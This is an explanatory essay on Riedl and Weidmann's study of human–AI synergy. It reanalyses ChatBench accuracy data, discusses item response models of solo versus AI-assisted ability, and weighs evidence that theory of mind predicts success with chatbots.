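# Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann on Human–AI Synergy and Theory of Mind

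## The question and the data

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University and Ben Weidmann of University College London ask who benefits from working with an AI chatbot, and on which tasks. Their main conclusion is that solving problems with an AI draws on a different ability from solving them alone. People with better theory of mind did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another party knows, believes or intends, and to act on that inference. For example, a user applies it when they realise that the chatbot cannot see the question on their screen and so type it out in full.

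### From human teams to people with AI

Riedl and Weidmann both came to this question from research on groups of people. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Young Ji Kim and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor of collective intelligence, meaning that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. How members worked together predicted this factor more strongly than their individual skill did, and their social perceptiveness also contributed. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Westby and Riedl tried to measure theory of mind directly. They built software agents that modelled team members' mental states from the messages the members sent, and used data from 145 people in 29 teams to turn these models into a running measure of each person's theory of mind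 ability.

Weidmann's earlier work addresses the problem of identifying which members make a team succeed. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, randomly assigned people to several teams, predicted how each team should perform, and looked for individuals whose teams consistently beat the prediction. These "team players" scored higher than others on a test of social intelligence but did not have higher IQs. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, applied the idea to AI. Participants led a group of AI agents through a problem and also led several human groups. In the working-paper version, Weidmann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between a leader's score with the agents and that leader's causal effect on human teams.

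The 2025 preprint follows the same logic as *Team Players*, with a chatbot in place of the teammates. Riedl and Weidmann estimate how well each person should do, then see who does better than that with the AI.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Most published scores for AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used, contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In a typical test, the model receives the whole question and all the answer options, and must often reply with a single letter.

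When people use chatbots, they paraphrase the question, leave out a number the problem depends on, or ask about only one step. They also bring their own knowledge and can reject a bad answer. A model's score when it works alone could therefore overstate or understate what people achieve with it, and finding out which requires watching people use it on the same questions.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, set out to do that. They took questions from five MMLU subject sets and removed those that failed checks for errors, which left 396: 95 in elementary mathematics, 95 in high-school mathematics, 38 in college mathematics, 84 in conceptual physics and 84 on moral scenarios. They recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers, and accepted only people in the United States who were fluent in English. The main study had 650 recruits, after pilots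 with 100 and 60. Recruits in the main study received $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

Each participant in the main study went through the following steps.

1. The software drew a subject at random (mathematics with a probability of 60%, physics and moral scenarios with 20% each) and then a batch of 12 questions in that subject.
2. It also drew one of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and one of two conditions, "answer-first" or "direct-to-AI".
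3. In Phase 1 the participant answered three of the twelve questions alone.
4. In Phase 2 the participant answered the other nine with the help of an unnamed "AI Chatbot". People in the answer-first condition gave their own answer to each question before they opened the chat. People in the direct-to-AI condition had the chatbot from the start.

Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could send up to twenty. The interface blocked copying and pasting the question text, so participants had to type the problem themselves. Including the pilots, the public dataset contains 7,148 answers from people working alone and 7,336 from people working with AI, along with the conversation for each AI-assisted answer.

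Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, using both the usual letter-only method and a "free-text" method. In the free-text method, the model received only the question and its options, and could write out its reasoning. Each model answered each question 50 times under each method.

Their main finding is that a model's accuracy alone does not predict the accuracy of people using it. Letter-only scores differed from the joint scores by an average of 21 percentage points, and free-text scores by 10. Question by question, free-text accuracy correlated with joint accuracy at only 0.45 or 0.46, depending on the condition. If people with AI had performed like the AI, the correlation would have been about 0.9. Combining the person's solo accuracy with the model's raised the correlation to only 0.55 to 0.63. The choice of model also made less difference to joint accuracy than to benchmark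 accuracy. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition.

The conversations help to explain this. Only 34% of them followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues also examined questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people using it got wrong. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations, so these users were mostly not ignoring good advice. In 69% of these cases, the user's first real message was not a close restatement of the question. This leaves room for Riedl and Weidmann's hypothesis that, if so much depends on what the user tells the model, some users may be reliably better at telling it the right things.

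### Two senses of synergy

"Synergy" can mean two things here, and the data support different conclusions about each. In the weaker sense, the person does better with the AI than alone. Someone who scores 50% alone and 70% with an AI has gained 20 points, even if the AI would have scored 90% by itself. In the strict sense, the pair must beat both the person alone and the AI alone. MIT Sloan calls the weaker sense "augmentation" and keeps "synergy" for the strict one. Its example of synergy is a bird image classification task in which people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

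Riedl and Weidmann mainly use "synergy" in the weaker sense, which is a good thing to measure. But readers will probably think of the strict sense, so it is worth checking whether ChatBench shows that. The figures below are averages of the accuracies that Chang and colleagues publish for each subject, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | People alone | People with the model | Model alone, letter-only | Model alone, free-text |
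|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 78% | 71% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 69–73% | 39% | 64% |

(The letter-only figures are for the version in which the model first sees five worked examples. The range for Llama covers the two conditions.)

People clearly did better with either model than alone. Whether there was strict synergy, meaning that they also beat the model alone, depends on which of the model's solo scores is used. People with GPT-4o beat its letter-only score but fell nine points short of its free-text score, so on average they would have done better by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. The free-text score is the fairer comparison, since the chatbot in the experiment could also write as much as it liked. Northeastern University's article about the study, *Want to get better at using AI?*, gives solo scores of 71% for GPT and 39% for Llama, which match the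 letter-only scores. Riedl remarks there that Llama alone seems "so dumb it can't really answer these questions", but it got nearly two thirds of them right when it could answer in free text.

Llama comes closer to strict synergy, because by both measures people working with it scored higher on average than people alone or Llama alone. But there was no single subject in which they did significantly better than both people alone and Llama's free-text answers. On moral scenarios they scored 72 to 74%, while people alone scored 79%. The overall advantage seems to come largely from people being strong in one subject and the model in others, so that the pair avoids the worst results of each.

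### What the reanalysis can and cannot show

Riedl and Weidmann describe their study as applying a new statistical framework to existing benchmark data, with a sample of 667 people. Chang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, recruited 650 people for their main study, so the sample of 667 must include some people whom the original analysis left out.

The framework belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and questions' difficulties together from right and wrong answers. ChatBench needs something of the kind because its participants answered different questions. Two right answers out of three mean more on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics, and item response theory gives credit accordingly. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

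P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann extend this model by giving each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with an AI (κ).

The design suits this purpose. The same people worked both alone and with AI, which is the minimum needed to tell the two abilities apart. Participants were randomly assigned a model, so a difference between GPT-4o users and Llama users is good evidence of the model's effect. Chang and colleagues collected the data for another purpose, so they had no reason to favour a theory about social skill.

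The data also have real limits. Theory of mind was not randomly assigned, and participants took no test of it, so any measure has to come from what they typed. People who write considerate messages to a chatbot may also be more careful, more literate or more used to chatbots. Chang and colleagues preregistered their own comparisons, but that registration does not cover Riedl and Weidmann's questions. There is also little evidence on each individual, since a participant in the direct-to-AI condition answered only three questions alone.

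Another difficulty is that people in the answer-first condition answered the same question twice, and no group tried again without AI, so some of the improvement might come from a second look. In the pilot data, however, 63 of the 66 changes from a wrong answer to a right one were to the answer the chatbot had given, so second thoughts explain very little. This figure doesn't show how much the person contributed, because we would expect the same result if users simply adopted the AI's answer and added nothing to it.

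Finally, each participant worked with only one model, so a high score could reflect a general talent for working with AI or a good fit with that model. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that a design with one AI partner cannot identify effects specific to the pairing. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them. We cannot tell from these data how far the results carry over to the stronger models, or to work that does not come with four answer options.

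### Versions of the preprint

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* first appeared as a preprint on PsyArXiv, an online archive for psychology papers, on 21 September 2025. The abstract of version 1 reports "significant synergy" and two distinct abilities but gives no effect sizes. The best-known figures, gains of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama, appear on Riedl and Weidmann's project page, which cites version 2. By October 2026 the preprint had reached version 4, which Riedl and Rosas cite. Their summary includes results on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and these bear much more directly on strict synergy than the average gains do.

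## Measuring ability alone and ability with AI

### The model

To measure how much an AI helps someone, a researcher needs to know how well that person would have done on the same questions without it. ChatBench does not always include this information, because participants who went straight to the chatbot answered three questions alone and nine different ones with the AI, and those nine may have been harder or easier. Riedl and Weidmann therefore estimate the difficulty of the questions along with each person's ability alone and ability with AI.

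A minimal model with these parts has two equations, one for each way of working:

Alone: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))

With AI: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − κ − m))

- θ (theta) is the person's solo ability.
- κ (kappa) is the person's collaborative ability, meaning how well they answer while working with an AI.
- d is the difficulty of the question.
- m is the effect of the particular AI model, which is larger for a more helpful one.

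This is a simplified version of the preprint's full model, which also includes moment-to-moment changes in a user's perspective-taking and may divide the effects differently.

Each person worked with only one AI model, so an individual's score with the AI mixes κ and m. Random assignment separates the two for groups but not for individuals.

Three solo answers give little information about a person's ability. Someone who gets all three right has a raw score of 100%, but they would surely get some later questions wrong. A Bayesian model handles this with a prior, which is an assumption about how abilities vary across people, made before seeing any answers. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all three questions have difficulty 0. This person's most probable ability is then about 0.9, which gives them a 71% chance of getting another such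 question right. Nine right answers out of nine would raise the estimate to about 1.6, or 83%. The prior moves every estimate towards the average, and the effect is largest for people with the fewest answers. Such models usually learn the width of the bell curve from the data, so each person's estimate also depends on everyone else's answers.

### A worked example

Ana and Ben are two invented users. Ana's solo ability is 0 and Ben's is 1, and both have a κ of 1.5. For simplicity, κ here includes the effect of the AI model. On a question of difficulty 0, Ana's chance of answering correctly with the AI is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%.

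| User | Difficulty | Alone | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (θ = 0) | 0 | 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| Ana (θ = 0) | 2 | 12% | 38% | 26 points |
| Ben (θ = 1) | 0 | 73% | 82% | 9 points |
| Ben (θ = 1) | 2 | 27% | 38% | 11 points |

Ana gains much more than Ben because she started lower and they reach the same ability with AI. But it would be odd if solo skill made no difference once people had an AI. Suppose instead that the AI adds 1.5 to each person's solo ability, so that Ben's κ is 2.5. Ana still gains more on the easier question (32 points to Ben's 19) because Ben had less room to improve, but Ben gains more on the harder one (35 points to Ana's 26). So who gains most depends on how hard the questions are and on whether people who are good alone also have a higher κ.

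Ana's 12% in the example is unrealistically low, because ChatBench questions have four answer options and a person who guesses blindly is right 25% of the time. Test designers often add a floor to the curve to allow for guessing. With a floor of 25%, Ana's chance of answering the harder question correctly rises from 34% to 53% with the AI, a gain of 19 points instead of 26. The size of a gain therefore depends partly on the curve the analyst chooses.

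### Two abilities or one

If the AI helped everyone equally, one number per person would be enough to describe their ability both alone and with AI. Riedl and Rosas, citing version 4 of the preprint, report a comparison between a model with one ability per person and a model with two. It uses expected log predictive density (ELPD), a score for how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to. The score for each answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A model that gave it 80% scores −0.22, and a model that gave it 60% scores −0.51. These scores are added together, and a higher total is better.

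Modeling ability alone and ability with AI separately improved the total by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming the one-ability model already allowed for an average boost from AI, this is good evidence that some people benefit from AI more than others.

The ELPD difference is weaker evidence that the two abilities differ by a lot. Under ChatBench's design, 667 people would give roughly 11,000 answers. Averaged over those answers, an advantage of 50.9 means that the two-ability model assigned the actual answer about half a percent more probability, for example 70.3% instead of 70%. Small improvements are normal because single answers are hard to predict under any model, but this one alone does not show that people often have a large gap between their two abilities.

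The test also does not show that the two abilities are unrelated. Abilities with a correlation of 0.9 would still be distinct, and a large enough sample would show that. Some popular summaries miss this. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by the makers of a product for evaluating how people work with AI, says that the skills for solving problems alone do not predict success with AI. Envisioning's *Human-AI Synergy* (2025), a glossary entry, similarly calls the solo score an unreliable guide to the collaborative one.

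Riedl and Weidmann report on their project page that high-ability users still perform best overall with AI. Riedl told Northeastern University, "High-skilled people remain high-skilled with AI." Ana and Ben in the table, by contrast, do equally well with the chatbot, even though one is stronger than the other when working alone.

The confusion may come from two meanings of "collaborative ability". Envisioning defines it as the extra performance a person gets from the AI. This boost could be unrelated to solo ability, or even smaller for people who do better alone, while total performance with the AI still rises with solo ability. In the second version of the example, Ana and Ben get the same boost of 1.5, but Ben does better with the AI on every question.

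Riedl and Rosas report a correlation of 0.80 between how much users benefit on questions the AI could solve alone and how much the same users benefit on questions it could not. This is not the correlation between θ and κ.

### How much people gain

Riedl and Weidmann estimate the gain over working alone at 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures come from their item response model, which adjusts for question difficulty and user ability. The gains in ChatBench's raw accuracies are smaller, at 20 points with GPT-4o (from 58% to 78%) and 8 to 12 with Llama (from 61% to between 69% and 73%).

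The difference between the AI models is fairly similar in the two sets of figures. It is 6 points in the estimates, and Chang and colleagues found 9 or 5 points in the raw scores, depending on the condition. The large size of both estimated gains still needs explaining.

The starting point may explain part of the difference between the estimated and raw gains. Northeastern University reports that people working alone were 56% accurate, which would make the raw gains 22 points with GPT-4o and 13 to 17 with Llama. The shape of the curve could account for much of the rest. Analysts often calculate the gain for a typical person on a typical question, where the curve is steepest. Ana gains 32 points on a question of difficulty 0, but only 9 on an easy question of difficulty −2, because she would get 88% of those right without AI. Her average gain over difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 is 22 points.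 A similar reduction would lower the estimates to about 20 points for GPT-4o and about 16 for Llama, close to the raw gains. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and the raw figures are the better guide to what happened in the experiment.

The raw data also weaken the blog post's most striking claim, that people with Llama reached 78% and so beat GPT-4o working alone. In the raw data, people with Llama reached 69 to 73%, which is about level with GPT-4o's letter-only score of 71% and far below its free-text score of 87%.

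### Who gains most

Riedl and Weidmann call AI a "cognitive amplifier" on difficult tasks. Riedl and Rosas report that users went from a wrong answer alone to a right answer with the AI on 17 to 19% of the easiest questions and 31 to 38% of the hardest. Some difference like this was almost inevitable, since people make fewer mistakes on easy questions and so have fewer to correct.

Riedl and Rosas also tested whether users differ in how their benefit from AI changes with question difficulty. Allowing for such differences made the predictions slightly worse, with an ELPD difference of −1.7. They estimate that the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only 16% as large as the main one. They found no sign that some users are especially good at using AI on hard questions and others on easy ones, so κ seems to be a fairly general ability.

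Riedl and Weidmann report that lower-ability users gained the most from AI. Riedl told Northeastern University that AI narrows the skill gap a little, but also that it "in a way, amplifies it", because the best people are still the best. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, because the gap shrinks if weaker users gain more, even if the order stays the same.

Chance can also distort a comparison of people's gains with their solo scores. A person who would get half of such questions right in the long run has a one in eight chance of getting all three solo questions wrong. That person would then look very weak alone and seem to improve enormously with the AI, even though much of the improvement would only reflect bad luck on the solo questions. Pooling information across people reduces this distortion, but with so few solo answers, the estimated size of the advantage for weaker users still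 depends a good deal on the prior.

### Ranking AI models by how much they help

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that by focusing on solo benchmark scores, the field "may be optimizing for the wrong thing", and that what matters is how much an AI improves the human–AI team. In the equations above, this means ranking AI models by m. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar change. They worry that tests that pit AI against people encourage developers to build replacements for workers. They also cite research showing that a more accurate AI can be a less useful partner, because people find it harder to predict.

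ChatBench gives the proposal some support. People using GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o did alone when it answered in free text, a loss that testing the model alone could not have revealed. Chang and colleagues also found correlations of only 0.26 and 0.27 between a model's accuracy on a question and how much people improved on that question when they had the AI.

However, the study does not show that the new ranking would differ from the old one. It covers only two AI models, and GPT-4o comes first either way. Other evidence suggests that the rankings might often agree. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on human–AI collaboration, the strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether the AI or the people did better alone. People with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger.

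A ranking by gain would also depend on who took the test. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other people did, so gains among volunteers on Prolific may not carry over to doctors or engineers. And the measure does not distinguish between giving people answers and helping them think. If an AI got every question right and its users copied it, the gain would be as large as possible.

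The practical obstacle is that testing with people is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues propose using solo benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick experiments, and real participants for systems close to release. Chang and colleagues built such a simulated user. Training it on part of ChatBench raised the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. That is a serious drawback if people differ in how well they work with AI, as Riedl and Weidmann find.

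### How far to trust the estimates

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four ways of fitting these models across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few test-takers or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Their test-takers were AI systems, which are usually few. Riedl and Weidmann have 667 people, so sample size is much less of a concern, but the distribution of abilities could still matter. If some users copy whatever the chatbot writes while others argue with it, κ might form two clusters, and a bell-shaped prior would pull the estimates for both groups towards the middle, where there are few people.

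The small number of answers per person is a bigger limitation. With the bell-curve prior used earlier, three answers reduce the uncertainty about someone's solo ability by about a quarter at best, and halving it takes twelve. Participants who answered first without the chatbot gave twelve solo answers, but those who went straight to it gave only three. Averages over hundreds of people can still be accurate, but individual scores are much less so, and employers should not use a test this short to pick out good AI collaborators.

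The minimal model also gives each question a single difficulty, whether or not the person has an AI, which does not fit ChatBench very well. High-school and college mathematics were hard for people but much easier for GPT-4o. On moral scenarios, people did worse with Llama than alone, despite an overall gain of 23 points.

It is also unclear how much of κ reflects skill at collaborating. Someone who typed every question in full and submitted GPT-4o's answers unchanged would beat the average user and get a high κ. In the pilots, Chang and colleagues noticed that most users found college mathematics too difficult and tended to accept the model's first answer without much interaction.

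Riedl and Rosas count "calibrated reliance" on the AI as part of κ, and *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) likewise makes patterns of reliance central to its formal definition of synergy. Including calibrated reliance is reasonable, since knowing when to trust an AI takes skill that trusting it every time does not. Comparing the two AI models could help to distinguish calibrated reliance from blind trust, because blind trust works well with GPT-4o but not with Llama, whose users did better on average than Llama did alone. A trait that predicts success with both models is therefore probably more than a willingness to accept answers.

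Effort is harder to rule out. People who try hard throughout will have a high θ and a high κ, which is compatible with the two measuring different abilities. But some people may enjoy chatting with an AI more than doing sums, and others may not bother to type out a long question. Their two scores would then differ because of motivation rather than ability.

Each person took part in only one session, which began with solo questions, so κ may partly reflect practice, tiredness or unfamiliarity with chatbots. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) emphasises that people may need to learn when to rely on their own judgement and when to take the AI's advice. A low κ after 25 minutes might therefore rise with experience. Retesting the same people a month later with a different AI model would show how much of κ is a lasting ability.

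## Theory of mind as a predictor of success with AI

### Scoring the messages

If some people do better with a chatbot than others, what are they doing differently? Riedl and Weidmann think the answer is theory of mind, and their evidence for it comes from what participants typed. According to *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators*, the study measured how people framed their questions, whether they provided context, and how they responded to the AI's answers. The post gives these examples, among others:

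| What the user does | Example | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Gives context | "I'm a beginner in physics" | High |
| Checks the answer | "Could you be wrong about this?" | High |
| Corrects a misunderstanding | "This is not what I meant" | High |
| Assumes the AI can see the question | "answer this question" | Low |
| Types keywords | "stomach hurts sharp pain" | Low |
| Asks something trivial | "how many years are in a decade" | Low |

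Riedl gave similar examples to Northeastern University. Some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" and never told it what the question was. Others explained that they were bad at maths and asked it to teach them as if they were 12.

ChatBench contains no medical questions, so the message about stomach pain is probably an illustration of the category and not something a participant wrote.

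Only some of these examples clearly involve theory of mind. Typing "answer this question" is a good example of its absence, because the user assumes the chatbot knows something only the user knows. But someone who asks how many years are in a decade may just be lazy, and the chatbot knows the answer. A score that combines all these behaviours may measure something broader, such as careful and engaged use of a chatbot.

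Researchers should check that different raters give the same message similar scores, and that people who score highly on ratings like these also do well on an established test of theory of mind. The second check would require testing new participants or going back to the original ones. The project page and Northeastern's article give neither the rating scale nor any coefficients, so they show the direction of the results but not their size.

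### What the scores predict

Riedl and Weidmann found that people with higher theory of mind scores had higher collaborative ability (κ) but not higher solo ability (θ). They also found that when a person did more perspective-taking than usual on a question, the AI gave better responses.

The within-person result is valuable because it compares each person with themselves. Suppose Ana usually sends the chatbot a few words, but on one question she explains what she has tried and where she got stuck, and she gets a better reply. Her intelligence, education and experience with chatbots are the same from one question to the next, so they can't explain the difference.

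Other things do change from one question to the next, though. Ana may have understood that question better, or it may have been shorter to type. For ChatBench, Chang and colleagues collected 10,828 ratings of how confident participants felt about each problem before trying it. Researchers could use these ratings to check whether people simply write better messages when they feel sure of themselves.

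The within-person result is also about the quality of the AI's response, which is only one step towards a correct answer. Riedl told Northeastern University that a user's theory of mind shows up in the prompt, which leads the AI to write a better answer, and this helps the user do better. But a clear explanation pitched at the right level can still contain a wrong number, and the user may not notice.

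The blog post adds that solo ability had no influence on the quality of the AI's responses. If that is right, it partly answers the suspicion that clever people just write better prompts. The answer is only partial because solo ability here means answering questions on maths, physics and moral scenarios correctly, and many people who write clearly are bad at college mathematics.

### Does AI help people with no theory of mind?

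Riedl and Rosas make a stronger claim in their later paper. They write that access to AI provides no benefit when theory of mind is zero (β = −0.07, interval from −0.84 to 0.70).

An estimate like this usually comes from a model of the following form:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × AI + c × ToM + g × (AI × ToM)

Here AI is 1 when the person has the chatbot and 0 when they don't, and ToM is their theory of mind score. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The benefit of having the AI is b + g × ToM. When ToM is zero, the benefit is b, which would be the −0.07.

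The best estimate of b is therefore almost exactly zero, but the interval is very wide. If β is in log-odds, a person who would get 50% right alone could get anywhere from 30% to 67% right with the AI, so the data are compatible with both serious harm and a large benefit. For comparison, Riedl and Rosas estimate the average improvement on questions the AI could not solve alone at 0.80, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01. The top of the interval for people with zero theory of mind lies inside that range.

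To show that there is no benefit, researchers would have to choose the smallest effect worth caring about, say 0.2 in either direction, and then show that the whole interval lies within those limits. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the interval would have to be about a quarter as wide as it is now, which would take roughly fifteen times as much data of the same kind.

A score of zero must be at or near the bottom of the scale here, though it marks the average on many scales, because the average person gained a lot from the AI. If few participants scored that low, the model is extrapolating from people who scored higher, which might explain the wide interval.

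Riedl and Rosas treat the vanishing benefit as a sign that the person and the AI produce something jointly. They reason that information held by only one of them would be there whether or not they engaged with each other. However, simple delegation would produce the same pattern. If the lowest score goes to people who never tell the chatbot the question, they will get no benefit even from an AI that knows every answer.

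### Other explanations

In the model above, the association is c without AI and c + g with AI, so testing the claim that theory of mind matters only when working with AI means testing whether g is above zero. Finding that c + g is clearly above zero and c is not isn't enough. Suppose the association with AI were 0.30, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.55, and the association without it were 0.15, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.40. Only the first interval excludes zero, but if the two estimates were independent, the interval for their difference would be about −0.20 to 0.50, so the associations might well be equal.

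Riedl and Weidmann describe theory of mind as predicting success "differentially", which is a claim about g. The later estimate also suggests that the benefit rises with theory of mind, because the benefit is near zero at the bottom of the scale and large on average. The interval is too wide to show how steeply it rises.

Theory of mind could seem to predict κ and not θ because of timing rather than social skill. Participants wrote all their messages in the second phase of the experiment, while using the chatbot. If some people got bored after the first phase, their messages would be careless and their answers with the AI would be worse, but their earlier solo answers would be unaffected. The answer-first condition can test this, because people there answered each second-phase question alone and then again with the chatbot. If theory of mind scores predict only the answers given with the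 chatbot, boredom is a much less likely explanation.

Effort is a harder problem, because a user who wrote "answer this question" may have known that the chatbot couldn't see the question and hoped to avoid typing it in full.

The scoring might also hide a modest positive association between theory of mind and solo ability (θ). People who tell a chatbot that they are beginners in physics are probably worse at physics, on average, than people who don't. If saying so raises their theory of mind score, it lowers the measured association with θ and could cancel out the real one.

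Some of the scored behaviour also depends on the AI. Users write "This is not what I meant" after a reply that missed the point, so bad replies can raise a user's score. That would weaken the link Riedl and Weidmann found between theory of mind and success with AI, but a good reply might equally encourage a thoughtful follow-up, which would strengthen it. Researchers could avoid the problem by rating only the first message in each conversation, or by measuring theory of mind on half of a person's questions and using it to predict performance on the other half.

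Chang and colleagues assigned questions and AI models at random, so people with low theory of mind did not systematically get harder questions or a worse chatbot. However, theory of mind itself was not randomly assigned. A direct test would ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to consider, before each message, what the chatbot does and doesn't know, and compare their results with the other half's.

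Riedl and Rosas report a similar experiment on AI agents. Each agent in a group of ten proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. In one condition, the prompt included an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. These groups behaved much more stably than groups without the instruction, and their members took on complementary roles. This suggests that prompting for perspective-taking can change how a group of language models coordinates. The experiment did not test whether the same advice would help a person answer a physics question correctly.

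### Evidence from teams and forecasting

Other studies avoid some of these problems, though most of them involve human teammates.

Westby and Riedl used a "hidden profile" task, in which each team member has information that the others lack. Teams of five had to identify the culprit in an art theft. Everyone saw one shared clue and one private clue, and they had five minutes to discuss them by text chat. For each person, a software agent tracked what that person and their teammates seemed to believe. Westby and Riedl measured theory of mind ability as the weight that the person gave to their teammates' beliefs. At a weight of 0, people rely entirely on their own information, and at 1 they treat everyone's equally. The agents matched people's actual decisions best at a weight of 0.45 but were best at finding the culprit at 0.95, which suggests that people gave their teammates' beliefs too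 little weight.

Westby and Riedl report that one version of their measure explained 51% of the variation in team performance. That version uses people's decisions as well as their messages, and those decisions also determine whether the team succeeds, so a high figure is not very surprising. A version based only on the first quarter of the messages explained 8%. This is a better test, because it predicts the result before the team has reached it. The 8% also compares well with the roughly 3% typically explained by the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, a standard test of social perceptiveness. But 8% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.28, and a simple correlation of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 29 teams. Like the ChatBench scores, this measure also comes from the same conversations whose success it predicts.

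Weidmann and Deming's *Team Players* has a better design for this purpose. It used a separate test of social intelligence and randomly assigned each person to several teams, so neither the conversation nor one lucky set of teammates could produce the result. Repeating the study with different chatbots as the teammates would answer most of the objections above.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming's leadership study provides the most direct link between skill with people and skill with AI. Orrell and Colard (2025), in *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World*, report that its 249 participants also worked on a hidden profile task. How well participants led people correlated strongly with how well they led AI agents (0.81), which suggests that similar skills work with both. But a leader in this task has to draw out facts scattered among the team members, and the AI agents were playing human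 teammates. A ChatBench user with a maths problem already has all the facts and needs help with the reasoning. The leadership study makes a shared skill more plausible, but it does not show that the ChatBench scores measure that skill.

A pilot study of forecasting also provides some support. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared forecasts people made with AI against prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Most participants either deferred to the AI or used it to confirm a guess they had already made, and those who sought confirmation did worse than the AI alone. A minority reasoned with the AI and matched or beat the market. Perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity distinguished this minority, while cognitive ability did not. The result is encouraging because it comes from someone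 other than Riedl and Weidmann and from questions whose answers were not yet known. But the study is only a pilot, and humility might explain much of the minority's success, since it would stop people from using the AI to confirm their first guess.

### When the AI repeats what the user already knows

People who take the AI's answer seriously can also end up rubber-stamping it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it is based on information the person already has.

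Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a user remembers a formula that makes B 75% likely. The AI uses the same formula and also recommends B with 75% confidence. The user has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%. But a user who treats the recommendation as independent evidence will multiply the odds, 3 to 1 times 3 to 1, to get 9 to 1, or 90%. If the formula is wrong for this problem, the user is now much more confident in a mistake.

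In this framework, the benefit of an AI's advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for using it badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger. The outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- When the overlap is low, people benefit from the AI even if they neglect it.
- When the overlap is intermediate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one helps.
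- When the overlap is high, it is never best to give a person the AI's advice. Either the person or the AI should decide alone.

MIT publicised the work in November 2026. According to the press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a more capable AI does more damage when overlap and neglect are both high, because its agreement is more convincing. In that case, trusting the AI slightly too little can improve decisions, because one error offsets the other.

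This is a mathematical model, and the evidence that people behave this way comes from other experiments. In one, radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to account for the overlap between the two, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI. One of the researchers, Alex Moehring, suggested to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could instead train AI tools to focus on information people aren't already using.

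To avoid correlation neglect, a user has to think about where the AI's answer came from as well as what the AI needs to be told. This kind of theory of mind is easy to miss in a list of good prompts, and good prompting can even make the problem worse. A user who explains their reasoning and asks "Is my approach correct?" gives the chatbot useful context, but if it then agrees, its answer may only reflect the user's own view.

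*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), a paper on creative work with AI, draws a similar distinction. It accepts Riedl and Weidmann's finding but argues that users learn to understand the AI so that they can get the output they want, and do not necessarily learn to judge that output. Users need both skills on ChatBench, especially with Llama, which made more mistakes.

### Does the user have to believe that the AI has a mind?

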